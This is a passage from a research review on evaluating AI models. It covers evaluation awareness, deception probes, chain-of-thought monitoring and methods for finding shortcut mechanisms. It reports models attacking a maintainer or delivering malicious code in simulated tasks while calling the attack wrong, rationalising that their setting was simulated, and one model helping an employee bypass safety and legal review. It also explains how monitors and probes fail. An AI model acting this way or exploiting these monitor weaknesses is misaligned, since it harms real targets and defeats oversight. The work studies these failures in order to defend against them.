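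If the model had attacked because it believed the maintainer was simulated, strong evidence against that belief should have made attacks less common. The replay therefore doesn't support this explanation, but it doesn't rule it out either. In the runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the task went on, it became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated, so the belief could have returned before the model acted.

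Järviniemi and colleagues think it more likely that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the goal of completing the task influences its conclusions about its situation. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that the year 2026 was a sign of a made-up world. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers had no access to the training process, so their account of the cause is still a hypothesis.

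The replay also shows that a model's stated judgement can fail to predict its actions. An evaluator who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have heard that it was wrong and might have expected the model not to carry it out. A question about a task and the task itself belong to different input regions, much like harmful requests in chat and harmful requests when the model has tools. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

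Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked under conditions where they said that doing so would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

Signs of a simulation also occur outside tests. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often a model expressed awareness of a simulation during the company's internal use. The signs can also be present when the consequences are real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet,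 and they broke into other organisations' systems. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's output describes its surroundings as simulated.

### Better scores and more suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how common this behaviour is. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and how often it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test.

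Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Later Anthropic models did so much less often, in 1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. But they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The lower rates could come from better alignment, greater suspicion or both, and the researchers say they can't confidently separate these explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement.

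All three conditions may hold for the newer models. They detect the test, and the researchers' reading of the replay transcripts suggested that models generally decided not to attack when they suspected an alignment test. How often they would suspect one during a real task of this kind is unknown.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The test may therefore overstate, rather than understate, how often it would attack targets it believed were real, although the attacks broke the rules of the challenge in either case.

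Mythos 5's low rate of suspicion makes its own results easier to interpret, since suspicion of an alignment test can't have suppressed much of its misbehaviour. However, the 2% figure counts only suspicion that appeared in its reasoning. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, though the question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

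In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). At that rate, an evaluator who excluded runs with stated suspicion would have about 12 left out of 300. Those 12 might also be unusual in other ways, for example because their tasks were less sensitive. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

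Anthropic's own assessment of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

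The 96% and the 43% come from different tests. The first is the share of cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while the second is the share in which awareness appeared to affect what it did. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. A model that abandoned a harmful plan and one that asked an extra question could both count towards the 43%. Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty about how common awareness is, and its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the possibility of underestimating it as a limitation.

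### Suppressing recognition

One way to estimate the effect on behaviour is to suppress the model's representation of being tested and rerun the same tests. The aim is to measure b, the rate of misbehaviour without suspicion, on inputs that would normally make the model suspicious.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests normally and in 5% when its representation of being tested is suppressed by steering. Recognition may have been reducing misbehaviour, or the steering may have damaged the model's judgement in general. Steering can do damage. At high strengths, it caused Qwen3-32B, one of the models Heidari and colleagues studied, to return empty replies. The evaluator would therefore need to compare the result with steering of the same strength along random directions, and check that the model still does ordinary tasks well. If random steering also raised misbehaviour to 5%, the increase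 would not be evidence that recognition had been reducing misbehaviour.

If the rate stays at 1%, the model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, or the intervention may have left the recognition intact. A fall in stated suspicion wouldn't show which explanation is right, because Heidari and colleagues found so little connection between what models represent and what they state. In their experiments, steering towards the "real user" side did not consistently lower stated awareness, but it was already close to zero and had little room to fall.

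A positive control would make a negative result more informative, as it did in Bayat Makou and colleagues' comparison of circuits. An evaluator could train a model to misbehave only when it sees no signs of a test, then check that suppressing the representation brings the misbehaviour out. If the misbehaviour stays hidden, the method is too weak to rule out hidden misbehaviour in another model. Even a successful check would show only that the method works on a model trained to behave differently under test, and a difference that arose in ordinary training might depend on other directions.

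A large, well-controlled steering effect would show that the original test results depended on the model recognising the test, and roughly how much they did on those tasks. It would not give the rate of misbehaviour in deployment, because the experiment would still use the test's tasks and a steered model's activations may differ from those of an unsuspecting model in ordinary use. To forecast that rate, an evaluator would also need to know how often the model suspects a test in deployment.

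## Whether monitors trained on some inputs work on others

Developers test models before release and monitor them in use. Some monitors are probes, and others are language models that read another model's written reasoning. A monitor could catch misbehaviour that no test anticipated. But developers also train and check monitors on a limited set of inputs, so a monitor can fail on new ones.

### Training a deception probe

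Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, studied probes that researchers train as follows:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, and insert it as the model's reply.
2. Run the model on this reply twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Save the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five, which could reveal whether the statement is true.
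4. Train a simple classifier to tell from the activations which prompt the model received.

A deception probe can be trained on a model's activations for the same statements under two prompts, only one of which mentions deception. Because the statements are identical, any difference in the activations comes from the prompt. The probe might detect an intention to deceive, or only that the prompt mentioned deception. It could score perfectly on new statements in either case, so testing it on more statements with the same two prompts can't show which one it detects.

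Good transfer between topics doesn't show that a monitor will work on other kinds of input either. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained each probe on a small model's lies about one topic (geography, science or history), and each scored an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But every lie followed a prompt that set up a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma acknowledges that the probes may have learned to recognise the prompt template.

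In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes with and without this kind of clue. They had three models answer about 1,500 questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, most existing probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed which answer was false. One probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another's from 0.901 to 0.328, though two others barely changed.

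Many of the probes were partly tracking whether the model followed instructions. In one test, the prompt asked for a sum with the answer in square brackets. The right answer came in round brackets and the wrong answer in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, which means they usually gave the wrong answer a higher honesty score than the right one.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on data that included prompts demanding the wrong answer, so that obedience no longer went with truth. It scored 0.976 when both answers followed the character's prompt. This is good evidence that the training data had caused much of the problem. It may not have been the only cause, because in Gemma 4 31B one earlier probe passed the obedience test and two similar ones almost perfectly, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt.

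### One probe for every kind of deception

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether better prompts could produce a probe that works for deception in general. They wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and other pairs that varied only the wording. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets of replies from Gemma-2-9b.

The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on a small validation set, raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best deception-specific probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, was on a dataset where models lie under pressure. In one example from that dataset, a prompt told the model to protect an aircraft maker's reputation, but the model truthfully said that the company had known about a software problem. The standard probe flagged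 this answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies did not.

The gain of 0.108 is too high to use as a forecast, because the researchers chose each probe after seeing how all of them scored, and some of those probes may have scored best by luck. But when they split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On new test sets they generated for the 16 kinds of deception, the probe designed for a given kind beat the standard probe in 12 cases but was among the top three in only eight.

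These results don't show that a model represents each kind of deception separately. Many of the probes gave similar scores to the same replies, and Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probes access a smaller number of shared directions. The information needed to detect deception was also present where the standard probe failed. In nine of the ten datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest.

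In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found an even larger gap in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. One type of probe reads the model's activations after a follow-up question asking whether its last reply was deceptive. This probe averaged 0.41 across four kinds of lie when they trained it on other data and 0.93 when they trained it on part of each test dataset.

### Different representations or narrow training data

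A probe can fail to transfer even if the model represents all lies in the same way. In a made-up example, one number in the activations rises by 1 whenever the model lies, and another tracks whether it is following instructions. The training prompts ask for lies, so lying also raises the second number by 3. Subtracting the average activations for honest replies from those for lies gives the probe the direction (1, 3). In the new data, the prompts ask for honesty, so lying lowers the second number by 1. Lies now score 1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2 relative to honest replies, so the probe rates them as more honest. A probe trained on both kinds of data could avoid this by using only the first number.

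In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They also used two kinds of lie. In sycophantic lies, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other kind, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected a false statement and a true one counted as the lie.

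Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of data. The probes for the five kinds of statement transferred well to each other's data but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. The probe trained on lies under inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of statement. A score that far below 0.5 means that the probe carried information about truth but tended to rank the statements in reverse, which makes sense because true statements were labelled as lies in its training data. A single probe trained on all the data worked about as well on each kind as that kind's own probe.

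The researchers could predict transfer very accurately from a measure of similarity between two probes, w_A and w_B:

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A × w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, so the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. This correlation accounted for 98% of the variance in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity, which gives dimensions along which the activations hardly vary as much weight as the others. A low cosine similarity between two directions, such as those for harm in chat and in tool use, is therefore weak evidence that they detect different things. The correlation can't replace a transfer test, though, because the evaluator needs labelled examples from the new region to train the second probe.

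*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) gives further evidence that a probe can miss available information. Yoo and Skapars trained a probe on role-played lies in Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. When they restricted the probe to about 14 selected dimensions, still training it only on role-play, the scores rose to 0.929 and 0.832. They needed labelled examples of the new lies to choose those dimensions. When a language model chose the dimensions using only descriptions of the role-play data, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

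All these results suggest that the probes failed because their training data was too narrow, since the right examples or dimensions largely fixed them. Other results from Ying and colleagues suggest that the representations themselves differ. After removing the directions that worked for every kind of data, they found others that worked well for one kind and were close to chance on the rest. Post-training also seems to have made the model's representation of sycophantic lies less like that of other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the statement types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but 0.62 in the chat version.

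A probe that detects deception on all inputs could be adding up several separate signals, so its success doesn't prove that the model has a single representation of deception. Similarly, a circuit found on a mixture of tasks can combine the mechanisms used for each task. This may not matter for a monitor, as long as the training data covers every kind of deception that will occur.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

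Researchers can produce as many instructed lies as they want, but developers mostly worry about lies that nobody asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive the user, while others only gave it an incentive to.

A probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.999 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed lies scored at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained and tested on spontaneous lies. The gap was much larger when probes had to classify lies by type. A probe trained on instructed lies correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, although it recognised 99.5% of honest replies.

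The model seems to represent instructed and spontaneous lies in partly the same way. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Adding the instructed fabrication direction while the model answered prompts that gave it only an incentive to lie raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, so the shared part also affects behaviour. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, which would make them better training data. The labelling could also make them better training data. A language model labelled the spontaneous lies by their content, while the instructed lies got their labels from the prompt, so a probe trained on instructed lies could learn to detect the instruction. The study used one model and artificial scenarios.

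Even a probe that reliably ranks new lies above honest replies may be unusable if its alarm threshold doesn't carry over. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used probes to decide which replies should get a more careful and expensive review during training. Less deception went undetected in larger models. But when the probe's training data came from a different source, keeping its detection rate high could produce too many false alarms for the method to be practical.

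### When the answer forms before the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor that reads this text doesn't need access to activations, but it can detect only what the text reveals. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied how far the text lags behind the model's internal progress in DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. They stopped at many points in the reasoning and tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

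- An attention probe combined the activations from all the tokens so far.
- In forced answering, the model had to choose an answer immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named an answer only if the text had indicated one.

The questions came from MMLU, which mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions that need several steps. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers compared how quickly each internal method and the monitor improved over the course of the reasoning. A difference near 0 means that they improved together:

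| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answering and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were not. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, although the probe had been more than 90% confident in the final answer since before the first step. But not all the text was performative, since changes of mind were less than half as frequent in responses where the probe was confident throughout as in the others.

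How much reasoning a question needs also depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance, and its answer became readable mostly in the second half of its reasoning.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar pattern in five small models. On most of their tasks, a probe predicted the final answer before the model wrote any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9. On logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most, the AUROC was only 0.69 to 0.88. Steering the models along the probe's direction often reversed their answers, and the models sometimes invented facts to fit, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. This shows that the direction influences the answer, but the researchers steered at every token after the prompt, so it doesn't show that the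 answer was fixed before the reasoning began.

### A readable answer is not yet a decision

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) raise a more basic objection in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. A probe that finds the name of a candidate answer just before the model writes it could be detecting the next word rather than the model's conclusion, because the activations at that point must contain what the model needs to produce the name.

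One experiment used artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. Two probes were trained on the model's activations at the token just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. One probe predicted the candidate the model was about to mention, and the other predicted its final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the next-mention probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

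But the result was reversed for Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* beat a simple baseline by 23 percentage points when predicting the next option mentioned and by 63 when predicting the final answer. It predicted the final answer well even before the text had referred to any option, so the next word doesn't explain why the probe could read the answer so early in that setting. The two experiments differed in model, task, probe and choice of tokens. Han and colleagues couldn't determine which difference mattered because some probes in their matched comparison failed to train properly.

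Their objection still limits what a probe can establish about timing. The answer a probe reads may be only the model's current best guess, which later reasoning could overturn. In one example from Boppana and colleagues, the probe reached 90% confidence in one option on a question about Python. The model then identified the question as being about a newer version of Python, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Anyone who had stopped the model at 90% and treated the answer as settled would have recorded the wrong one.

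### Necessary reasoning that leaves something out

Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that if monitors fail because models don't need their written reasoning, they should work when models do need it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues found counterexamples, mainly in Qwen3-8B. They gave the model difficult thyroid cases and kept those it had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without written reasoning. They then removed one fact about the patient at a time and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

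If p₁ is the success rate with the fact and p₀ the rate without it, then the fact influenced at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ of the correct answers. For example, if removing the patient's sex lowered the success rate from 50% to 40%, then sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. On average, this lower bound was 19% for sex and 24% for a field in the record called "query on thyroxine", but the written reasoning almost never used either.

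The patient's sex and the other field influenced the diagnosis mostly during the model's written reasoning, perhaps by slightly biasing many steps, rather than only at the end. The researchers tested this by letting the model reason without the fact, then adding it once the answer had settled. Adding it this late had only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the other field.

Bürger and colleagues suggest that monitoring may become reliable when a behaviour requires many consecutive steps of reasoning specifically about that behaviour. They haven't tested this, and their experiments involved harmless influences in models with at most 31 billion parameters. The bound also covers only how often a fact influences responses, so it can't identify which ones.

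### Between easy and hard tasks

If a developer tests a reasoning monitor on easy tasks and it catches every problem, the result shows only that the problems tended to appear in the reasoning text. They didn't have to appear there, because the models often didn't need the text for such tasks. On harder tasks, a model is more likely to rely on the text for its computation, which removes one reason for the monitor to fail. But results on easy tasks can't show whether the monitor would detect a bias that spreads across a long chain of reasoning. To test this on hard tasks, the developer could add and remove possible influences, as Bürger and colleagues did, and compare their effects with how often the text mentions them.

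When a probe validated on easy tasks is used on hard ones, its accuracy may hold up better than its timing. Boppana and colleagues trained their probe on MMLU, and further training on 20 questions from the harder GPQA-Diamond barely improved its accuracy there. But on GPQA-Diamond it couldn't predict the answer until much later in the reasoning, because the answer took longer to form. A developer who wants to use a probe to stop an agent before it acts therefore needs to measure how much warning the probe gives on hard tasks.

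A reasoning monitor's success on hard tasks is weak evidence that it will work on easy ones. If it worked because the model had to reason in writing, it loses that advantage once the model can solve tasks without doing so. This can happen even on the same tasks, because a more capable successor may find them easy.

The difficulty of the misbehaviour matters most, and it can differ from the difficulty of the task around it. An agent might need thousands of words of reasoning to write a complex program but none to decide to leave a flaw in it. The monitor's record on complex programs would then be a poor guide to whether it would catch the flaw. A developer can test this by having the model attempt the misbehaviour without written reasoning. If the model succeeds, a clean transcript is weak evidence that it behaved well, however hard the rest of the task was.

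## Searching for changes of mechanism before release

Tests aimed at a rarely used mechanism can reveal its failures far sooner than random tests, but the evaluator first has to find inputs that trigger it. For example, the evaluator can group inputs by how the model processes them, or change one feature of a prompt at a time and look for an abrupt change in the model's behaviour.

### Relevance maps and the Clever Hans study

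Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, looked for similar shortcuts in image classifiers.

The researchers studied a deep neural network and an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, that both recognised horses well in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text near the edge, and the older model relied on it. When the researchers cut out the tag, that model's score for "horse" fell sharply. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from car to horse. Removing the tag barely affected the neural network.

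The researchers found this with relevance maps, which divide a classifier's score among the pixels of a picture. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units, those units receive relevance of 4 and 2.

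Inspecting thousands of maps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered them with a method called SpRAy:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture of a class, such as horses.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small grid, for example 20 by 20.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. Estimate how many groups the links form. To do this, build a matrix L = D − W, where W records which maps are linked and D how many links each map has, and calculate its eigenvalues. Each completely separate group contributes an eigenvalue of 0, and nearly separate groups contribute values close to 0. A jump in the sorted eigenvalues therefore suggests the number of groups. Four maps linked in two separate pairs, for instance, give 0, 0, 2 and 2.
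5. Assign the maps to groups and look at examples from each.

For the older model, this produced four groups of horse pictures. In one, the model relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, one of upright pictures and one of wide ones, it relied on the source tag. Clustering the photographs themselves gave only one well-connected group, so sorting the test set by appearance would probably have missed the model's reliance on the tag.

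The two source-tag groups also show that there can be more groups than mechanisms. The model seems to use the same shortcut in both, but the tag is in a different place in each.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps by hand. The network needed square pictures, so they had filled the gaps at the edges by copying the outermost pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced plain blue strips. One group of maps suggested that the network treated these strips as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers confirmed this by filling the edges in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, and sky blue lowered it much less.

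Sorting each picture into one group can hide that a model uses several strategies at once. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, split a classifier's "basketball" score for a single picture into four parts, from the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. An evaluator who put that picture in a "ball" group would overlook the other three.

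### Grouping prompts by the connections they use

Rai and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models, using connections inside the model instead of pixels. Their method, DCD-Cluster, groups the prompts before searching for circuits:

1. For each prompt, score every connection by its effect on the answer.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total, and record each connection as 1 if kept and 0 if not. If five connections score 60, 30, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this keeps the first three.
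3. Compress the resulting list, which has about a million entries for Llama-3.1-8B, to 20 numbers that preserve as much of the variation between prompts as possible.
4. Cluster the prompts by these numbers.
5. Find a separate circuit for each group in the usual way.

For each of three models, the researchers mixed about 1,000 prompts from two to four tasks, and every group the method produced contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, the method found four groups of IOI prompts and three groups of sequences. The circuits for the sequence groups worked well on sequences and hardly at all on most IOI prompts, and the reverse was true of the IOI circuits. When the researchers split the same prompts into random groups instead, the circuit for each group worked on both tasks.

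Differences within a task were harder to find. DCD-Cluster kept the two variants apart in all seven pairs where each variant's circuit had failed on the other's prompts. For IOI, 100% of the prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant, and for entity binding 87% to 99% did, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits for these groups separated the variants less clearly. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and more weakly in a fifth. Random groups showed a boundary between variants in two pairs. On the other pairs, where at least one circuit had transferred, DCD-Cluster was not consistently better than random grouping.

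It can also separate prompts that don't need different circuits. In Llama-3.1-8B, it put sums of two numbers and sums of three numbers in different groups, although the circuit found for each kind of sum was as faithful on the other kind as the circuit found for that other kind. Separate groups are therefore only a reason to test whether circuits transfer between them.

The method would need some adaptation for safety tests. For each prompt, it requires a right and a wrong next token, plus a second prompt of the same length that lacks the relevant cue. An evaluator might use the first word of a refusal and the first word of a compliant reply as the two tokens, but a harmful plan carried out over many tool calls has no single token to score.

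### The number of groups and rare mechanisms

An evaluator doesn't know in advance how many groups to look for. SpRAy estimates this number from the jump in the eigenvalues, but Lapuschkin and colleagues show with artificial data that the jump disappears once the groups overlap heavily. DCD-Cluster can use the gap statistic, which compares how compact the groups are with how compact they would be in random data with no real groups.

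The gap statistic worked well enough on mixtures of tasks, but it split the smaller single-task mixtures into too many groups, typically about ten when only two or three variants were present. For the single-task experiments, Rai and colleagues therefore set the number of groups to the number of variants, which they knew because they had written the prompts. The results on the seven pairs show what the method can do when someone supplies the right number. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the number automatically is still unsolved for these mixtures.

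Sorting prompts into too many groups is probably safer than sorting them into too few. Transfer tests can show that two groups belong together, but if one group contains two mechanisms, its circuit may combine them and work on every prompt in the group, so the mistake could go unnoticed.

Rare mechanisms are a more serious problem. Rai and colleagues sampled the variants evenly, so each made up a substantial share of the prompts, and their results don't show whether the method would find a mechanism that the model seldom uses. If the sample includes only one or two examples of a mechanism, the algorithm will probably add them to a larger group. Deliberately adding unusual prompts takes less work than enlarging the sample, but the evaluator needs some idea of which features to vary.

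### Changing one feature at a time

An evaluator can also look for important features from the outside, by editing prompts and comparing the replies. SURF, the tool that found strange replies in several commercial models, searches for prompts that cause a chosen kind of behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, developed a tool at Anthropic called CHIVE that starts from an unexpected behaviour and looks for its cause:

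1. Draw 30 replies from the model to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real users' conversations with chatbots.
2. Have a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the replies and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour, which stays fixed from then on.
3. Have an Opus agent propose causes and test them with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, draw 30 new replies, and have another model answer the fixed question for each one.
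4. Have a judge score from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Average five scores and keep the explanation if the result is at least 8.

One case involved a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and misstated it in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 replies. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also caused the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

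A jump like this is strong evidence that the names affect Gemma's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model switches mechanisms. Karvonen and colleagues say their explanations concern behaviour, not internal computation. Gemma may do the arithmetic only when the names are neutral, or it may always do the arithmetic but also respond to the names.

Some of the behaviours they found are more relevant to safety. In one, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review and legal oversight. CHIVE traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". An evaluator who tested the request without that instruction could have reached the wrong conclusion about how the model behaves with it.

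Chance limits how small an effect CHIVE can detect. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two sets of 30 replies has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. The researchers therefore counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15. They also excluded edits that changed several things at once and effects that didn't recur when another agent repeated the edit. Each check removed roughly a tenth of the cases.

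The 30% minimum excludes most of the failures that matter for a release decision. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of replies and an edit seems to stop it. The evaluator would need about 300 replies without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below 1%. A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1.90, excluding the computation to run the model under test, and studying rare behaviour would require many more replies per edit.

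### Whether reading activations helps

Running an edit is the direct way to find out whether it matters, but evaluators sometimes want to know what caused a behaviour when no clean edit is available. Karvonen and colleagues used CHIVE's results to test whether tools that read activations can help. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour by at least 30 points. Some agents could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

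- An activation oracle answers questions about a set of activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

The AUROC scores on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma-3-27B were:

| Agent | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
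| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools didn't help with 1,497 edits for Qwen3-8B either. Giving the agents more calls or different instructions made no difference.

The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour. It also led Opus to predict more often that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

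Sometimes a tool misled the agent. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

Anthropic often uses tools like these in its assessments of new models. In a post on the company's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive evidence for now. They note that CHIVE mostly finds simple behaviours, and that the tools may more easily detect the more sophisticated behaviours in Anthropic's assessments.

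Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, made a similar point in the discussion of the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* (2026). He called the study a fair test and said the result lowered his opinion of the tools. But he expects them to be most useful when prompts are hard to edit, for example when a model avoids causing harm because it suspects a test but doesn't say so. Another participant asked whether the tools mostly suggested wrong causes or missed the right ones, and whether many of the behaviours were simple associations from training that leave little to detect.

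Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because changing the activations would come close to running the experiment that the agent was supposed to predict. So the result isn't evidence against circuits or transfer tests.

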